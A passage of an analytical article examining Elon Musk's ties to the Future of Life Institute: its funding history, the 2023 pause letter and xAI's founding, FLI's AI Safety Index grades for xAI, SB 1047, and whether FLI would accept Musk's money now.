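Johanna Björklund, an AI researcher at Umeå University in Sweden, told Narayan and colleagues that such statements were "meant to raise hype" and that a pause was unnecessary. She wanted stricter rules on transparency instead. Gary Marcus of New York University, who had signed the letter, called it imperfect but right in spirit. He shared her concern about secrecy and argued that the big companies were hiding so much that society would find it hard to defend itself.

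### Was the Musk Foundation FLI's main funder?

Narayan and colleagues wrote that FLI was "primarily funded by the Musk Foundation". They took this from the EU Transparency Register, where organisations that lobby the European Union report their funding. They also named two other funders from the register: Founders Pledge, a London charity linked to effective altruism, and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

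Reuters repeated the claim in its March 31 story about the disowned citations, then corrected that story to say that the Musk Foundation was "a major, not the primary donor". ThePrint, an Indian news site, still carried the uncorrected version in 2026.

Buterin's absence from the three names could explain the mistake. Without his enormous gift, the Musk Foundation would almost certainly have been FLI's largest donor in 2021, so anyone who relied on those names would reasonably have concluded that Musk was the main donor. My guess is that Buterin may have been missing because he is a person who gave cryptocurrency, while the three names are all organisations.

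The Silicon Valley Community Foundation holds donor-advised funds for many rich people, so readers who see it in a list of funders can learn little about whose money it was.

FLI's tax data, collected by ProPublica, show Musk's share more clearly. If he paid his whole pledge by 2020, he had provided about three-quarters of what FLI had received by then. With 2021 and 2022 included, contributions to FLI total $684 million, and his $14 million is about 2% of that.

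Calling Musk FLI's "primary donor" would have been correct in 2019 but was badly wrong by 2023. "Major donor" is defensible as history, but it gives a slightly false impression of FLI's position when it wrote the pause letter. FLI had received almost nothing from any donor in 2022, and Buterin's gift was enough for it to operate for many years without Musk, so Musk had very little financial power over it.

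Musk could still have influenced FLI as an adviser and an old ally. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter, and no evidence contradicts him. Reuters kept the phrase "Musk-backed campaign" in its headline after the correction. The phrase was accurate because Musk had signed the letter, but so had more than 1,800 other people by then.

### xAI and the charge of self-interest

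On March 9, 2023, thirteen days before the date on the pause letter, Musk's representatives registered a company called X.AI in Nevada, with Musk as its director. The press discovered the registration in mid-April. Musk then said in a television interview that he planned to build a rival to ChatGPT, and he formally announced xAI on July 12. A six-month pause starting in late March would have lasted until late September.

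These dates are the best evidence for the charge that Musk wanted his competitors to stop while he caught up. OpenAI was far ahead, and he was starting from nothing. The letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so xAI could have gained on its competitors by hiring researchers, buying chips and training its first models without breaking the pause. It released its first chatbot, Grok, in November 2023, and by the company's own figures the model behind it was weaker than GPT-4.

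Tegmark had already answered a version of this charge in March. "It's quite hilarious," he told Reuters, describing people who thought Musk was trying to slow down the competition. He denied that the campaign was an attempt to take away OpenAI's lead and said it was "not about one company". The accusation looked weaker then than it does now, because the press didn't find X.AI until two weeks later. His point about drafting answers only the charge against FLI, since Musk could have signed the letter for selfish reasons without helping to write it.

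A pause would have helped any laboratory that was behind, including Mostaque's. But many signatories had no laboratory. Russell had been warning about advanced AI in public since 2014, and neither he nor Bengio needed Musk's company to succeed. If it made sense for them to sign the letter, Musk's own interest in a pause is no reason to think the letter's argument was wrong.

Musk's record also counts in his favour. He had called for regulation of AI in 2014, when he had no AI laboratory to protect, and had given FLI $10 million. His support for a pause followed naturally from opinions he had held for nearly nine years. He may also have doubted that anyone would stop, in which case signing would have brought him no commercial advantage. No leading laboratory announced a pause.

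Even if Musk was sincere, he had a conflict of interest. When he asked other AI companies to stop, he should have told the public that he was starting his own, so that readers could take that into account. It is quite possible that he both feared a race and wanted to win it. He had done much the same in 2015, when he paid for safety research in January and helped found OpenAI in December.

Dori-Hacohen thought Musk's signature was also inconsistent with how he ran Twitter. The letter warned that AI could flood the internet with propaganda, and she called it "pretty rich" for him to sign when misinformation had reportedly increased on Twitter after he bought it. Twitter was also about to charge researchers for access to its data, which she said had directly affected her lab's work on misinformation.

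### FLI's grades for xAI

FLI has since assessed Musk's company in its AI Safety Index, which began in 2024 and grades leading AI companies on how responsibly they develop and release their systems. FLI chooses the questions and collects the evidence. A panel of outside experts then grades each company in each area, and FLI averages the grades.

xAI started near the middle. In the summer of 2025 it got a D, with a score of 1.23 out of a possible 4.3, and came fourth of seven companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). That July, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released its new model, Grok 4, without a safety report. In the winter edition that December, xAI was again fourth, this time of eight, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Tegmark told Fortune (2025) that the reviewers found it "jarring" that companies were chasing superintelligence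 without a plan for managing it safely. He blamed a lack of regulation.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) gave xAI a failing score of 0.65, below the 0.7 needed for a D-, the lowest passing grade. xAI fell to seventh of nine companies. The table compares its grades with those of Anthropic, which came first.

| Area | xAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D- | C+ |
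| Current harms | F | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D | B- |
| Existential safety | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | B+ |
| Overall | F | C+ |

The Future of Life Institute listed progress at six of the companies but none at xAI. It found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there, or of any continuing work on existential risk. xAI had published a fuller safety framework, a document describing how it would deal with dangerous abilities in its models. But the institute found no procedure linking the framework's danger levels to release decisions, so the framework would not require xAI to hold back a model that tests showed had crossed one of the company's own limits.

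xAI's failing grade in existential safety is especially damaging for Musk, who had told a jury three months earlier that AI could kill everyone. Somebody with that belief should be expected to do well in this area. But five other companies also failed, and none got more than a D+, so xAI's failure is less unusual than Musk's warnings make it look.

xAI's fall from a D to an F may not be entirely due to changes at the company. FLI added two questions to the section on current harms, one about how companies respond to serious incidents and another about military uses of AI. xAI failed that section. It also didn't answer FLI's survey, while five of the nine companies did. A company that keeps quiet about a good safety practice will get less credit for it, so the grade partly measures openness.

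FLI is also not neutral. Two of its 37 questions are whether a company has endorsed FLI's own 2025 statement on superintelligence and whether it answered FLI's survey. Both fall under information sharing, where xAI got a D, one of its two best grades, so they can't explain its failing grades in other areas.

Stuart Russell, one of the panel's seven members, had won one of the 2015 grants that Musk's gift made possible and was now helping to grade Musk's company. Individual grades are confidential, so his grade for xAI isn't known. In a comment published with the results, he said that companies in general had backed away from earlier promises to release systems only with adequate safety measures.

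xAI's failing grade is good evidence that FLI is not protecting Musk in 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported xAI's fall to seventh place, so the result was not hidden. The grade is weaker evidence about 2023, when Musk and FLI still appeared to be allies and FLI had not yet started grading companies.

### SB 1047, superintelligence and a slowdown

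Musk did support one bill that would have restricted xAI, California's SB 1047. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down, and it would have exposed them to lawsuits if their carelessness caused a catastrophe. In August 2024 Musk wrote on X (formerly Twitter) that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. FLI also supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

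Musk's support for the bill is the best evidence from these years that his concern about AI was more than a way of hurting rivals. xAI was building models large enough for the bill to cover, so he was asking for rules that would bind his own company. The bill didn't order anyone to stop, so it gave xAI no time to catch up, and the safety paperwork and risk of lawsuits would have been at least as hard for a young company as for Google. A cynic could still answer that the bill would have annoyed OpenAI, which Musk was suing, and that a post on X takes little effort.

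Musk and FLI were further apart by October 2025, when FLI published its statement on superintelligence. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that people could do it safely, and strong public support. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, signed, but Musk does not appear to have. Signing would have been awkward for him because the ban would have applied to xAI's main goal, whereas the 2023 pause would have left the company free to grow.

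FLI asked for research in 2015, a six-month pause in 2023, and an open-ended ban in 2025. By then Musk, who had earlier paid for safety research, owned one of the companies that FLI wanted to stop.

By August 2026, xAI had become SpaceX's AI division, and SpaceX had bought Cursor, a maker of AI programming tools, for $60 billion. At a meeting with Cursor employees that month, Musk reportedly said that AI would inevitably become too advanced for people to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before other companies did. *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) summarised a report of his remarks in The Information, a technology news site.

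Landymore thought this made no sense, since it shouldn't matter who builds first if nobody can control the result. It is more coherent in light of what Musk had said at the OpenAI trial in April, when he compared AI to a clever child who will outgrow its parents but whom they can first teach to be good. If that is right, it matters a great deal who teaches it. But the argument requires xAI to be a better teacher than its rivals, and FLI's reviewers had just found no sign of a serious safety team there. It also gives every other company the same reason to hurry, if each trusts itself most.

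A month after that meeting, Musk backed Anthropic head Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, as did Altman and Demis Hassabis, according to Axios's December 2026 article *AI leaders beg*. Musk's support doesn't necessarily contradict what he told Cursor's staff, because someone can want to win a race that will happen anyway and still prefer that everybody slow down together.

Such support is easy to give, however, until somebody has to act on it. FLI had made this criticism of Musk's competitors in July, pointing out that Anthropic and OpenAI would pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could check. No company had promised to go first. Musk's backing for the September call would mean more if xAI had offered to do something its rivals had not.

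### Does Musk still advise FLI or give it money?

Expo and VICE World News both described Musk as an outside adviser to FLI in January 2023. It is unclear whether he still has that title, but FLI's current statements make it unlikely that he has any real influence. FLI says in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that donors have no role in its decisions, apart from Jaan Tallinn, who sits on its board. That rule excludes Musk, a past donor. It would still allow him an advisory seat without any power, and he seems never to have had more than that.

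There is better evidence about money, because FLI's total income limits what any one person can have given.

Donations in 2022 were negligible. In 2023 they totaled $4,874,714, so Musk could have given several million dollars that year, though there is no sign that he did.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) recorded $21,136,620 in contributions for 2024, but it reported that individual and new donors gave only $85,000 that year and that its endowment covered the rest of its spending. These statements can both be true if other charities hold the endowment and send money back to FLI, which then counts it as a contribution. FLI had passed hundreds of millions of dollars to other charities in 2022, and had only about $5 million in net assets at the end of 2024.

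FLI's entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026) supports this explanation. It shows that FLI received about €38.49 million in gifts in 2025, of which about €38.46 million was an unrestricted donation from the Lightcone Foundation. FLI says its endowment covered the gap between its income and spending that year, so Lightcone probably holds part of the endowment. All other donors together gave between €20,000 and €40,000, so if Musk was among them, he gave at most €40,000.

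The Musk Foundation's own records are less useful. Its 2024 tax return, *Form 990-PF*, reports $474.3 million in grants and at least one payment into a donor-advised fund, which could hide a gift to FLI. The limits on FLI's income apply whatever route the money took, so they are more informative than a search for Musk's name. Grantable, a database of charitable funders, still lists safe AI among the foundation's interests, although FLI was not among its ten largest recipients in 2024. About $370 million went to an organisation that runs a school in Texas.

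Musk therefore gave FLI little or nothing in 2022, 2024 and 2025, and probably nothing in 2023. FLI no longer depends on gifts of the size he used to make. It reports spending $46.2 million in 2025, so his original $10 million would have covered about eleven weeks of that year's spending.

### Would FLI accept his money now?

FLI now says on its finances page that it refuses money from big technology companies and from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, and it names Anthropic and "Elon Musk's SpaceXAI" as examples. An earlier version of the page had the same rule but named no AI companies. On the current page, FLI still credits Musk with paying for its first grants.

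Read literally, the rule is about companies, so it doesn't cover Musk himself. It doesn't obviously cover the Musk Foundation either, since a private foundation is legally separate from its founder's businesses.

Tallinn's case suggests that FLI treats people differently from companies. He was an early investor in DeepMind and later in Anthropic, has given FLI money, and remains on its board. FLI says he follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors. If owning part of an AI company disqualified a donor, FLI would have to explain why it didn't disqualify him.

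Musk's position differs somewhat from Tallinn's because Tallinn doesn't run Anthropic, while Musk controls SpaceX and decides what its AI division does. The reason for refusing company money is presumably that a company might expect gentler treatment in return, or that the public might think so. Both worries apply just as strongly to a cheque from Musk, and they also apply to one from his foundation, where he is president. At the end of 2024, about $14.1 billion of the foundation's $14.7 billion in assets was in company shares, so the money it has for charity also depends on business.

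FLI could therefore accept a personal gift from Musk without breaking its written rule, but doing so would defeat the rule's purpose. It could reduce the problem by accepting only an unconditional gift, as it did from Buterin, but the public would still wonder whether the gift had influenced xAI's next grade.
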